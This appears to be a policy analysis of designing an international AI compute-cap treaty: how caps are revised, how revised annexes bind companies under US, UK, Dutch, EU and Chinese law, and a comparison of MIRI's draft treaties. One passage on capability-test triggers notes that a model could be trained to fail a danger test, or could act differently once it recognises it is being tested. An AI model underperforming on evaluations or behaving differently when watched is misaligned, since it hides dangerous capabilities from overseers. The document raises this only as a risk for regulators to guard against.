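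One precaution is to limit the override to a permitted band. Legislatures could authorise the council to assume any yearly efficiency gain between twofold and fivefold. After two years it could then set the cap between 4 × 10²² and 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, but could not leave it at 10²⁴. This adapts the ceiling from the model by Amador and colleagues so that it changes over time. If the true yearly gain were tenfold, even the bottom of the band would be four times too high, so the council would need a faster way to tighten the cap than to loosen it. Governments that fear being held back by a rival will want a limit on that power too, such as an end date for any cap below the band.

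Expiry dates can put similar pressure on the parties, depending on what happens when a cap lapses. If the cap disappears, a government that dislikes it only has to wait. If the old cap continues, the parties get the slow loosening they wanted to avoid. If a cap half as large replaces the old one, governments whose companies want to train bigger models have a reason to negotiate before the deadline. They may also refuse to join a treaty with such a clause, particularly if they expect to be outvoted.

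Capability tests could correct the index when it misses a sudden advance. The treaty might provide that if a model trained with K FLOP passes an agreed test for a dangerous ability, the cap immediately falls to K/m, where m is a safety margin. Suppose the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP and a model trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP gives expert help with designing a virus. With m = 3, the cap would drop to 10²³ FLOP until the council had studied the case. The parties would not need to know the rate of algorithmic progress to apply this rule.

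The trigger works only after someone has built the dangerous model, so it protects only against later ones. A developer could avoid the trigger by training the model to fail the test, and a model that recognises it is being tested may perform differently in use. Independent testers with access to the model before release would reduce these risks. The test would also need a definite pass mark. Reason calls it debatable whether the near-doubling in the pace of progress that METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research. A treaty could set a doubling as the threshold that triggers a temporary reduction and a review. A mistaken measurement would then keep developers from larger training runs for some months, whereas under the Sanders and Casar bill the same finding could make a model illegal.

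## Giving revised annexes force in domestic law

When a treaty council lowers the compute cap, by formula or by vote, the new cap binds states but not companies, which have to obey only domestic law. If that law still contains the old cap, a company may train up to it. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, so the government would be in breach even though its developers had done nothing illegal.

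Some countries close this gap with dynamic incorporation, in which a domestic law refers to whatever version of a treaty annex is in force, so changes apply at home without a new statute. In other countries, an agency or the legislature adopts each change. Dynamic incorporation is faster, but in the United States it raises a constitutional question that the Supreme Court has never answered.

### From the council's vote to a company's duty

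Suppose the United States belongs to a treaty whose annex caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP. On 1 March the treaty council votes to lower the cap to 3.3 × 10²³, because training has become three times as efficient in a year. Governments have 60 days to object, and the change binds them 30 days after that. The State Department asks the Commerce Department whether to object, and Commerce advises against objecting. From 30 May, the United States has an obligation to the other parties to comply with the new cap.

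An American company has planned a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP for June. Whether it may go ahead depends on how Congress wrote the statute that carries out the treaty:

- If the statute bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the run is legal, and the United States breaks the treaty by allowing it.
- If the statute bans training above the limit in the annex "as amended", the run is illegal from 30 May without any further step.
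- If the statute tells the Commerce Department to set the limit, the run becomes illegal when the department's rule takes effect, which could be in May or the following winter.

Congress has used all of these methods to protect the ozone layer. The Clean Air Act defines the Montreal Protocol as including later adjustments, so the Act's references to the protocol update when the parties adjust it. In 1997 the parties adjusted the protocol to end the production of methyl bromide, a widely used pesticide, in developed countries by 2005. For this chemical, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to follow the schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and not to impose a stricter one. The EPA sets the exemptions from that ban by regulation.

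### Are a treaty body's decisions law?

The methyl bromide exemptions led to the main American case on this question. The Montreal Protocol lets the parties approve exemptions for "critical uses". In March 2004 they approved 8,942 tonnes for the United States for 2005. Companies could produce 7,659 tonnes of this, and the rest was to come from existing stocks. The parties also agreed that each country should take its stocks into account. The EPA authorised the full 7,659 tonnes, although the national stockpile was apparently at least as large as the whole year's allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the EPA for departing from the parties' decision.

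In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against NRDC. It held that the parties' decisions were not law under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. If they were law, the court reasoned, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate. The court avoided ruling on whether Congress could do this by treating the decisions as political commitments. It reasoned that if the members of a treaty on saving fuel later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think that American traffic law had changed.

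The ruling leaves more room for an AI treaty than this comparison suggests. Both sides agreed that the decisions were not "adjustments", which the Clean Air Act expressly covers, so the court did not consider whether adjustments have automatic force. In a separate opinion, Judge Edwards stressed that nothing in the protocol suggested the decisions would bind domestic courts, and that the decisions filled gaps in the treaty instead of interpreting its words. *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments. A decision can bind the United States in its relations with other countries even if American courts will not enforce it.

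The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid the problem in NRDC by writing the first cap into the annex and providing that each new figure replaces the previous one. The implementing statute could refer to the annex as amended. A treaty that only told the parties to agree on a cap later would be much closer to what the D.C. Circuit called an "agreement to agree".

NRDC was at least able to bring its case, because it could show a likely injury to its members. By the estimates before the court, the EPA's rule gave each person a lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000, or two to four cases among the group's nearly half a million members. Nobody has a comparable model of the danger from an oversized training run, so a group that sued the government for ignoring a lower cap would find it harder to show an injury.

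### Can Congress leave the number to a foreign body?

The constitutional doubt comes from the nondelegation doctrine, under which only Congress may legislate. Congress can still let an agency fill in the details of a law if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have rarely found that Congress failed to provide one. Pennington and Zorn (2023), in *The Controlled Substances Act*, count only two times the Supreme Court struck down a federal law for delegating too much to the executive, both in 1935.

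In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a six-justice majority of the Supreme Court kept the test, though several justices had seemed ready to make it stricter. The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" money from telecoms companies and to update the services the fund supports as technology advances. The Court held that "sufficient" set both a minimum and a maximum on what the agency could collect, and that the agency still had standards to follow when it updated the services. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably tell an agency to keep lowering the compute cap so that the cap never allows more capable models than it did at signature.

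The commission also relied on a private company to project the fund's costs and revenues. The Court accepted this because the company's figures could not take effect without the commission's "say-so", however freely the commission gave it. Under the commission's rules, the resulting charge counted as approved after 14 days, but by then the commission had already reviewed the figures and published the charge. An American agency that reviews and issues a treaty council's new cap would therefore be in a strong position. A cap that became domestic law only because no one in the U.S. government had objected would be easier to challenge.

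Pennington and Zorn, lawyers who have worked on drug policy, think an international body should be treated with at least as much suspicion as a private company. Neither belongs to the US government, and American voters cannot remove the people who run either. Presidents have raised the same concern. In 2003 Congress passed a law on the diamond trade that would take effect only once the president certified that the World Trade Organization or the UN Security Council had approved it. President George W. Bush said this would unconstitutionally give legislative power to international bodies, and treated the certification as his own choice.

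A defender of automatic updating can reply that Congress has long made its laws depend on outside events. In 1892 the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that let the president suspend some of its provisions, because Congress had specified when he could do so. In 1939 it upheld tobacco standards that applied only to markets where two-thirds of growers voted for them. A treaty council's vote might similarly count as a condition that Congress attached to its own limit. The analogy is imperfect because the growers could only accept or reject standards from an American official, whereas the council would choose the limit itself. But the United States would have a vote in the council and a right to object, and Congress could repeal the statute at any time.

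Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority in 2025 but wrote separately that the nondelegation doctrine has an even smaller role in national security and foreign policy. The New Republic reported that he took a similar view of the major-questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. Because his reasoning rests on the president's own constitutional powers, it would support a cap lowered by the president to carry out a treaty more than one lowered by a council made up mostly of foreign delegates. In either case, Congress should explicitly authorise the revisions, since a lower cap could stop projects worth billions of dollars.

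The Supreme Court has not decided whether Congress may give a treaty body's future decisions automatic force in U.S. law. It has also not decided whether an agency's adoption of a foreign body's figure counts as approval when the agency has no power to refuse.

The use of foreign inspectors could prompt a similar objection. *Summer 2026 Update* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2026) describes a dispute over a private authority that polices American horse racing. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in 2026 that the authority could not investigate and penalise people without supervision from a federal agency. The agency could review the penalties afterwards, but the judges considered that too late. The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same statute. To reduce this risk for an AI treaty, American officials could order each inspection of a data centre and accompany the international inspectors.

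### Ships and drugs

American law already gives revised rules on pollution from ships domestic force largely automatically. The *Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships*, which Congress passed in 1980, defines the MARPOL convention as including amendments "which have entered into force for the United States". The Act makes it unlawful to violate the convention and a felony to do so knowingly, with civil penalties of up to $25,000 for each day.

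Congress does not vote on changes to the annexes that the Act covers. Either the EPA or the department that runs the Coast Guard advises the secretary of state at least 30 days before the international deadline for objections. The secretary of state then decides whether the United States will object. Amendments to the main convention still go to the Senate. Congress made a similar choice for whaling, where the secretary of state may object to a new rule if the secretary of commerce agrees, according to the U.S. Code's *Acceptance or rejection by United States Government of regulations, etc*.

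This procedure is fast only for annexes that Congress has already named. In October 2005, the government sent Congress a bill to add MARPOL's annex on air pollution, and the resulting law dates from 21 July 2008, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*. An AI statute should therefore name from the start every annex the council may later change, including those that set the rules for counting compute and the number of chips that triggers inspection.

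Congress kept more domestic control over psychoactive drugs. Under a 1971 convention, the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs can add a drug to an international list or move it to a stricter one. The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* sets out the American response:

1. Before the commission votes, the Department of Health and Human Services publishes the proposal, takes comments and recommends a position. Its recommendation is "binding on the representative of the United States".
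2. After the vote, the health department checks whether American controls already meet the new requirement. If they do not and the department agrees with the UN decision, it asks the attorney general to begin the ordinary domestic procedure for controlling the drug.
3. If the health department disagrees, it can ask the State Department to accept the decision only in part or to seek a review at the UN.
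4. If the domestic procedure will miss the convention's deadline of 180 days, the attorney general issues a temporary order with the minimum controls that the treaty requires. The order expires when the permanent controls take effect.

The public comment stage can be short. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *International restrictions for five drug substances under consideration* describes a round in which officials accepted comments until 27 February for a UN meeting in March.

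The Controlled Substances Act is stricter about drug treaties that were already in force in October 1970. If one of them requires control of a drug, the attorney general "shall issue an order" controlling it, without the usual hearing or findings. Pennington and Zorn argue that this is unconstitutional because it lets UN bodies determine what is a crime in the United States. The government could answer that the attorney general still chooses the most appropriate American schedule. But the attorney general cannot leave the drug uncontrolled, so this provision is harder to defend than the procedure for the 1971 convention.

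The temporary order is the most useful part of the drug law for AI. The Commerce Department could impose the new cap at once and hear objections afterwards. A developer might lose a few months on a large training run if the department later withdrew the cap, but the country would not have to choose between a hurried permanent rule and a breach of the treaty.

### Consent before the change exists

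These statutes take effect at home only if the new cap validly binds the United States. The Senate may not have to approve each new cap separately. The legal scholar Jean Galbraith argued in *Prospective Advice and Consent* (2012) that the Senate can consent to international commitments before the president has negotiated them.

Under a compute treaty, the Senate could consent in advance to any cap within a stated range and vote again only on a cap outside it. George Washington tried something similar in 1792, when he asked the Senate whether it would approve a peace treaty with Algiers that cost no more than $25,000 at signature and the same amount each year. The Senate agreed, but the treaty that American negotiators made in 1795 cost far more, so Washington had to send it to the Senate.

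Modern arms control treaties have allowed smaller changes without a new ratification. Under New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, a Bilateral Consultative Commission could agree on such changes to the protocol and annexes if they did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". The Senate accepted this arrangement when it approved the treaty. But it required the president to consult the leaders of the Foreign Relations Committee before the commission considered measures to strengthen the treaty, so that they could discuss whether a measure was really an amendment.

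A lower compute cap would affect substantive obligations, so a clause like New START's would not cover it. A commission with the same powers could revise a reporting form or correct the conversion rate for a new chip, but its authority would be uncertain if the new rate let one country keep twice as many chips outside monitored sites. An AI treaty should therefore list the numbers that the council may change, even when the change affects substantive obligations, and the permitted range for each.

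The Senate can ask to be told about revisions without asking to vote on them. When it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required the president to notify the Foreign Relations Committee within ten days of any proposal to add a chemical to the convention's lists, so senators could complain before the United States was bound by the change.

Advance consent still takes away later senators' power to block each new cap, which 34 of them could otherwise do. This is easier to justify if the original senators knew the strictest and loosest caps they were approving. They should also give their consent expressly, since members of Congress rejected the Clinton administration's claim that a defence act had already approved one of the 1997 ABM agreements. American lawyers generally agree that a treaty cannot create a federal crime by itself, so the House of Representatives would also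 have to pass the implementing statute before a company could be punished.

### Britain, the Netherlands, the EU and China

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for delegating too much. Since 2015, the Merchant Shipping Act has allowed ministers to write regulations that refer to an international instrument "as modified from time to time". A change made at the International Maritime Organization can then bind British shipowners on the day it binds Britain. The government's practice is to tell Parliament beforehand, but Parliament does not have to approve the change. A similar clause for AI would bring revised annexes into force quickly and be legally safe, but the legislators who passed it would be trusting ministers to object to revisions when necessary.

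The Dutch system can be even more direct. Routine annex changes normally need no new vote in parliament. Under Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions and decisions of international organisations can bind people directly once the government has published them, if their content is suitable. They then override conflicting statutes. A cap stated as a number of operations might qualify if the treaty addressed developers as well as governments. The Netherlands would still need a statute setting the penalty before it could imprison anyone for exceeding the cap.

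In the EU, most of the political control comes before the treaty body votes. Under Article 218(9) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council adopts the EU's position whenever such a body is about to make a decision with legal effects. The Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief proposes the position, and the European Parliament must be informed but has no veto. Article 218(7) goes further and lets the Council authorise a negotiator in advance to accept changes made through a simplified procedure, on conditions the Council sets. This advance authorisation is close to Galbraith's proposal for the Senate.

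The EU's Court of Justice held in *Sevince* (1990) that a treaty body's decision can give people rights directly if it is clear and unconditional. The EU would be unwise to rely on that ruling to impose duties on companies. To bring the AI Act's threshold into line with a new treaty figure, the Commission would have to adopt a delegated act and wait out the usual period for objections.

In China, if the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratified a compute treaty, each new cap might also need its approval, because amendments follow the same procedure as treaties. The committee could avoid this by approving a simpler procedure for changing the annex. The constitution does not settle what force treaties have in domestic law, so companies usually learn their duties from Chinese statutes and ministry rules. These can appear quickly. For example, China's industry ministry issued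 a new list of controlled chemicals in June 2020, the same month the Novichok additions took effect.

The delays in this table are rough estimates of the time between an annex change binding the state and a duty on companies.

| Party | Who decides whether to accept an annex change | How the change reaches companies | Likely extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ships | Secretary of state | The statute refers to the annex as amended | None, unless new regulations are necessary |
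| United States, drugs under the 1971 convention | Health department | The attorney general issues a rule or temporary order | None if the order is ready in time |
| United Kingdom, ships | Ministers | Regulations refer to the treaty as modified | None |
| Netherlands | Government, unless parliament reserved approval | Direct effect after publication, or a Dutch rule | Days if direct, months if not |
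| European Union | Council, before the treaty body votes | A delegated act, in the case of the AI Act | 3 to 6 months after the Commission acts |
| China | State Council or Standing Committee | A ministry rule | Weeks, or about two months if the committee must meet |

If a new cap took effect on 30 May for American companies but at the end of July for Chinese ones, a Chinese developer could use the two extra months to finish a large training run above the cap. To prevent this, the treaty could have the cap take effect everywhere on the same day, once every government has certified that its domestic rule is ready. It should also set a final date, because a government that wanted a delay could withhold its certificate.

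### Writing an American statute that can keep up

Congress can reduce the legal risk without slowing every revision. It should begin by stating the cap's purpose and how to measure progress towards it. For example, the statute might require the Commerce Department to hold the capability of permitted models at its level when the agreement was signed, using published estimates of algorithmic progress. Congress may argue for months over such a standard, but this does not delay later revisions.

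Having an American agency adopt each new cap would answer the objection that foreigners were making American law. The delay this adds depends on the procedure. In the methyl bromide case, the parties decided in March 2004, and the EPA proposed its rule in August and issued the final version in December. With training efficiency tripling each year, a cap would loosen 2.3-fold in those nine months. A temporary order might take two weeks, during which the cap would loosen by about 4%. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules that involve a foreign affairs function from the usual notice and comment, but courts do not always accept that a rule qualifies. Congress should therefore explicitly authorise the temporary order.

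The adopting agency would also be under the president's control. Hickman and colleagues report that in June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. A president who disliked a lower cap could order the agency to leave the old one in force. Under the *Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships*, people whose interests are harmed can sue officials who fail to perform a mandatory duty. An AI statute could allow similar suits and set a deadline for adopting each cap, though plaintiffs would still have to prove an injury.

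A permitted band, like the one suggested for the treaty council, also helps in an American court because it shows how far Congress has allowed the number to change. Revisions inside the band need no extra time. A revision outside it needs a new statute, which can take years. Congress took nearly three to add MARPOL's air pollution annex. If the band is too narrow, the agency will reach the limit of its authority just when progress is fastest.

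Members of Congress may want a chance to block a particular cap, but they cannot give that power to a committee or to one chamber. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let either house overturn the attorney general's decision to allow a deportable immigrant to stay. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights in this way only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president.

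Congress can still require the government to wait (for 60 days, for example) while it considers a joint resolution of disapproval, although the president could veto the resolution. The waiting period would loosen the cap by about 20% if it began after all the other steps. It would not loosen the cap if it ran during the treaty's own 60-day objection period, and Congress could then act before the United States was bound.

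An expiry date gives legislators more power than a disapproval vote does. If the agency's authority ends after five years, both houses must pass a new law to renew it, and either can refuse by doing nothing. *Chadha* allows this, because nobody is overturning an executive decision. It is safer for the whole authority to expire when the treaty's term ends than for each cap to have its own expiry date, because a cap that lapsed after six months would leave the United States bound by treaty to a limit it no longer enforced at home.

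| Drafting choice | Extra delay for an ordinary revision | Loosening of a fixed cap if efficiency triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Stated standard | None | None |
| Agency adoption with full notice and comment | About 9 months | 2.3 times |
| Agency adoption by temporary order | About 2 weeks | 1.04 times |
| Band | None inside it; perhaps years outside it | None inside it |
| Waiting period for Congress | 60 days, or none if it runs alongside the treaty's period | 1.2 times, or none |
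| Expiry of the whole authority | None until renewal is due | None until then |

If the Commerce Department waited for the treaty change to take effect after 90 days, then spent nine months on a rule and gave Congress another 60 days, American developers would not have to obey the new cap until about 14 months after the council's vote. By then the old cap would have loosened 3.6-fold, and the United States would have been in breach for 11 months. If the department instead published its proposal before the vote, as the health department does with drugs, it could issue a temporary order during the objection period and have the new cap in force at home on day 90.

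## Draft agreements that lock some provisions and free others

Once domestic law can bring a new cap into force by day 90, drafters must still decide which parts of the treaty can change that fast. In a layered agreement, legislatures ratify the purpose, membership terms, inspectors' rights and exit rules, and later governments can change these only by going back to the legislatures. The text also names the numbers, definitions and technical lists that a council or expert body may revise more quickly. Researchers have published several draft AI agreements that mix fixed and flexible parts, and the drafts differ mainly in who may change what.

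### Sorting the clauses

Drafters can sort the clauses by asking how fast each one ages, how much power it moves, and who gains from weakening it.

How much a provision's ageing matters depends on how long it takes to amend. Ratifying an amendment would probably take about two years, which is far too long for a compute cap but hardly affects an inspector's right to enter a data centre.

Changing a clause shifts power if it alters what a company may build, which buildings foreigners may enter or when a state may use force. The more power a change would shift, the stronger the case for requiring a legislature to vote on it. Who would make the change also matters. A council whose governments would benefit from a looser cap should be able to loosen it only within limits, even if the council has the best information.

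| Clause | How fast it ages | Power it moves | Who gains from weakening it | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Slowly | Very much | Anyone who wants to build it | Ratification |
| Inspectors' right of entry | Slowly | Much | A state that cheats | Ratification |
| Notice period for leaving | Slowly, unless construction speeds up | Much | A leader who wants to leave | Ratification |
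| Council's voting rule | Slowly | Very much | Governments that expect to win the votes | Ratification |
| Compute cap | Within months | Much | States whose developers train near the cap | Council decision inside a ratified range |
| Boundary of restricted research | Within months | Much | Developers with new methods | Council decision inside ratified limits |
| Conversion rate for a new chip | With each new chip | Some | The country that makes the chip | Expert panel, with a right to object |
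| Reporting form | Quickly | Little | Almost nobody | Expert body alone |

The cap and the research boundary are the hard cases, because they age quickly and also move a lot of power.

### The MIRI draft of November 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects that superintelligence built with current methods would most likely end in catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes its draft as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later. The two countries form an Executive Council, which could admit more members. The Council appoints a Director-General to lead a Coalition Technical Body.

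| Articles | Main content | How the parties change it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Bans superintelligence | Amendment by the Council |
| II and IV | Ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval above 10²² | Technical body, unless a Council member vetoes |
| III | Creates the Council and the technical body | Amendment by the Council |
| V to VII | Move groups of more than 16 H100s to monitored sites, track chip production and check how owners use chips | Technical body for details, subject to veto |
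| VIII and IX | Restrict research on AI methods and chips | Technical body for definitions and checks, subject to veto |
| X and XI | Cover intelligence, inspections of suspected sites and disputes | Technical body for some details of Article X; otherwise amendment |
| XII | Allows sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military action | Amendment by the Council |
| XIII | Provides for tests that show whether thresholds need to change | Technical body chooses the methods |
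| XIV and XV | Cover amendment, a review every three years and withdrawal | Amendment by the Council |

Scher and colleagues set the 10²⁴ FLOP cap slightly below the compute behind the leading models of August 2025, to leave a margin for better algorithms. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Nobody can withdraw the ones already released openly, so a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP stops developers from heavily modifying them. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve each run in writing. An inspector from either country could therefore stop a company in the other from training a model with a hundredth of the compute the cap allows.

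If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Council acts by consensus, so either the United States or China can block approval. If the cap then returned to 10²⁴ FLOP, Scher and colleagues estimate that a company with ten thousand H100s could complete a run of that size in about 1.2 days, assuming fast, low-precision arithmetic.

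The technical body may make ordinary changes unless a Council member vetoes them. Read literally, this makes an emergency change harder to keep than a routine one, because only the emergency change needs both governments' agreement. The draft also sets no deadline for a veto and does not limit the emergency power to tightening restrictions. If a country outside the agreement were about to overtake its members, a Director-General could call inaction a security risk and raise the cap for thirty days, and the models that companies trained in that time would still exist afterwards.

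Amendments to the main text take effect when the Council reaches consensus. The Council must send its proposals and reasons to all parties, but parties outside the Council can only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues argue that consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it, and they note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has never needed an amendment because review conferences have adapted it. But a Council member could also use its veto to stop another government from lowering an outdated cap. Their main answer to this problem is the research ban, which should keep algorithms from improving much. The same two governments control both routine revisions and amendments, so the distinction between fixed and flexible provisions hardly matters for them.

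Inspection rights belong among the fixed parts, but they are weak for suspected sites. A short-notice inspection of such a site needs the Council's consensus, so the United States and China can each refuse one on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, from which Scher and colleagues took the idea, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote against it within twelve hours. Permanent monitoring of declared sites and each country's own intelligence would partly make up for this weakness, but inspectors would still need a right of entry to a secret data centre.

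A party may leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, the others may still act against any superintelligence project on its territory. These terms penalise leaving, but a government that had decided to race would probably refuse to give up its chips. Scher and colleagues concede that UN sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention tougher options, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's clusters. A switch would work even if a president ignored Congress and the courts, but a rival or a hacker could also use it to shut down a country's data centres in a crisis.

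### What the draft leaves to legislatures

The draft has no article on ratification or entry into force, although several of its deadlines run from entry into force. For example, states have 120 days from that date to move their covered chip clusters into declared sites. The draft involves legislatures mainly through Article IX, in which the parties promise to pass any statutes needed to punish restricted research. An American president could send the same text to the Senate or try to conclude the agreement alone.

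Even after the Senate approved the agreement, the American member of the Council could agree to an amendment that no senator had seen. Congress could prevent this by statute, as it did in 1945 when it authorised the United States to join the International Monetary Fund. Under that statute, nobody may accept an amendment to the Fund's founding agreement for the United States unless Congress authorises it by law. A similar rule for AI would let the Council revise thresholds but require Congress to approve changes to the main text. The president's lawyers might object to such a rule, as they have to limits on withdrawal.

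MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. It describes a path that starts with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then adds secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. Executives could take these steps without their legislatures, and the incident channel of September 2026 resembles one of them. Ratification becomes a pressing question at the next stage, when the two countries negotiate binding limits.

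### The treaty published with the book

MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that many people, including members of Congress, had asked what legislation would help, and that MIRI's technical team wrote a preliminary sketch in response. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same 10²⁴ cap, thirty-day emergency power and twelve months' notice, but distributes control very differently.

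Its Executive Council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the parties elect. If they cannot agree on a change to a threshold within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six governments could raise or lower the cap for every party, and neither the United States nor China could stop them. This rule is fast and prevents one government from blocking an urgent reduction, but the US Senate seems very unlikely to accept it.

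The main text is much harder to change. Under MIRI's *Article XIV*, a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and every party must then accept it. If the Council recommends the amendment, silence counts as acceptance, but a single objection within 90 days still blocks it. With fifty parties, each with an independent 2% chance of objecting, the amendment would have only a 36% chance of passing. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a conference of the parties can overrule an objection to a technical change.

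The book's draft therefore separates its fixed and flexible parts more clearly than the November text does. However, the treaty's most important number, the cap in the main text, is among the flexible parts, and the draft doesn't limit how high it can be set. The draft also seems to reverse the usual role of annexes, since the Council alone can change the cap, while a conference of all the parties must adopt and revise the annexes. MIRI acknowledges that its writers are "not well-versed in international law" and expects governments to redraft the text.

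### A treaty with conditions instead of a ban

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that allows large training runs under supervision. A compute threshold determines which models need oversight, ideally including military ones. National AI safety institutes set and revise the threshold and decide how to calculate it, and they may add measures other than compute. They also approve the intervals at which evaluators test a model during development. If the institutes judge the risk unacceptable, governments must ensure that development pauses. Unlike several other proposals, this one has no exemption for an international research institute.

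The fixed part is the duty to audit and, if necessary, to pause. An outdated threshold is easier to correct under an audit requirement than under a ban, because lowering it subjects more companies to audits without stopping their work. It is therefore reasonable to let experts change the threshold without legislative approval.

Much then depends on what the institutes consider unacceptable, and Scholefield and colleagues do not specify how the institutes would settle a disagreement. An institute may get deep access only to models built by companies in its own country, so the other institutes would have to accept its results. The American institute could end up deciding whether American companies must pause, while the Chinese institute decides for Chinese companies. Because the institutes belong to governments, a new leader could also weaken the treaty by appointing a more lenient director.

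### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

Under a one-way rule, a council can lower the cap with a small majority, or on an official's order, but needs much wider support to raise it. Neither MIRI draft has a full version of this rule, since the vetoes in one and the majority votes in the other apply to both raising and lowering the cap.

The case for a one-way rule is that lowering the cap unnecessarily is easier to undo than wrongly leaving it alone. Companies can later make up the months of training they lose to an unnecessary cut. If the council fails to make a necessary cut, someone may train a dangerous model, and nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. Companies also mostly press for a higher cap, and better algorithms allow more capable models under the same cap, so a bias towards tightening offsets both.

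Critics can reply that such a rule may entrench an error. Suppose that training efficiency has stopped improving, but the council's quarterly estimates are noisy. Half of them show a false gain, which leads to a 20% cut in the cap, and half show a false loss, which should lead to an increase. If the council can cut the cap easily but almost never raise it, it will typically make four mistaken cuts in two years, leaving the cap at 41% of its proper level. A leading state could also support a cut to keep its rivals from catching up and then refuse to reverse it.

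Limited duration can correct such errors, because a reduction that expires needs fresh support to continue. It also changes how much evidence a council should demand at the start. Let p be the chance that a reported danger is real, H the harm from ignoring a real danger, and C the cost of an unnecessary reduction. Lowering the cap is worthwhile when

p > C/(C + H).

Suppose H is 100 and an unnecessary reduction costs 20 a year. If the reduction expires after three months, C is 5 and the council should act when p is above about 5%. If reversing it takes two years, C is 40 and the council should wait until p is above about 29%. A rule that makes loosening hard can therefore make a careful council slower to tighten.

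A thirty-day reduction would be too short, because a developer could postpone a training run until it lapsed. Six months would give testers more time to study the danger, and a majority of the council could renew the reduction if the danger persisted. If renewal required consensus, one government could end the reduction.

The MIRI draft puts time limits on emergency changes but not on the agreement as a whole. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in aligning AI with human aims, but the articles contain no such conditions. If the United States thought the danger had passed and China disagreed, the restrictions would continue, and the United States could lawfully escape them only by withdrawing and giving up its chips. Finke's five-year term would correct this kind of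 error more reliably, but a government that wanted to race could wait for the term to end.

### Three events under four designs

Suppose the United States and China have a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and efficiency normally triples each year. They might have chosen any of these designs:

- **Ratified amendments only:** legislatures approve every change, and a party may leave on twelve months' notice.
- **Executive agreement:** the two governments change the terms by exchanging letters.
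- **Layered treaty:** a council moves the cap within a ratified range, with 60 days for objections and 30 for developers to adjust. Legislatures must approve any cap above the ceiling. They must also vote on withdrawal within 30 days of a request, and four months' notice follows.
- **MIRI draft:** the November 2025 text, with only two Council members.

The times cover the international change and leave out any further delay in domestic law.

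| Design | A discovery calls for a cap ten times lower | Industry wants a cap ten times higher | A new leader wants out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified amendments only | About 2 years. Either government, 34 senators or China's Standing Committee can block it | About 2 years, with the same blockers | 12 months. The Standing Committee can block China's exit; no settled rule lets Congress block an American one |
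| Executive agreement | About 30 days. Either government can block it | About 30 days. Either government can block it | Whatever notice the text requires, perhaps none. Nobody in the United States can clearly block it |
| Layered treaty | 90 days. Either government can block it | 90 days up to the ceiling; about 2 years above it, when legislatures can also block it | About 5 months. The legislature can block it, if the leader obeys the law |
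| MIRI draft | At once for 30 days. Either government can then end it | Perhaps days. Either government can block it | 12 months. The text gives no legislature a vote |

When a laboratory finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the MIRI draft allows the quickest response. But if an American agency needs two weeks to issue a temporary order, the emergency cap binds American companies for only about half of its thirty days. The government whose company made the discovery also has the most to gain from letting the cap return to 10²⁴. The layered treaty is slower at first, but its reduction of the cap becomes permanent unless a government openly objects.

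Industry pressure is most dangerous under the executive agreement, because two leaders could raise the cap within a month as part of an unrelated trade deal. If an increase needs ratification, 34 senators can stop it, but companies would get almost the same result by waiting, because a fixed cap loosens ninefold in two years. Under the MIRI draft, they could also ask the technical body for an exception. It may authorise runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for activities the Director-General considers safe, and these can proceed unless a government vetoes them. Under the layered treaty, companies would have to persuade legislators to raise the ceiling, or the council to raise the cap as far as the ceiling allows.

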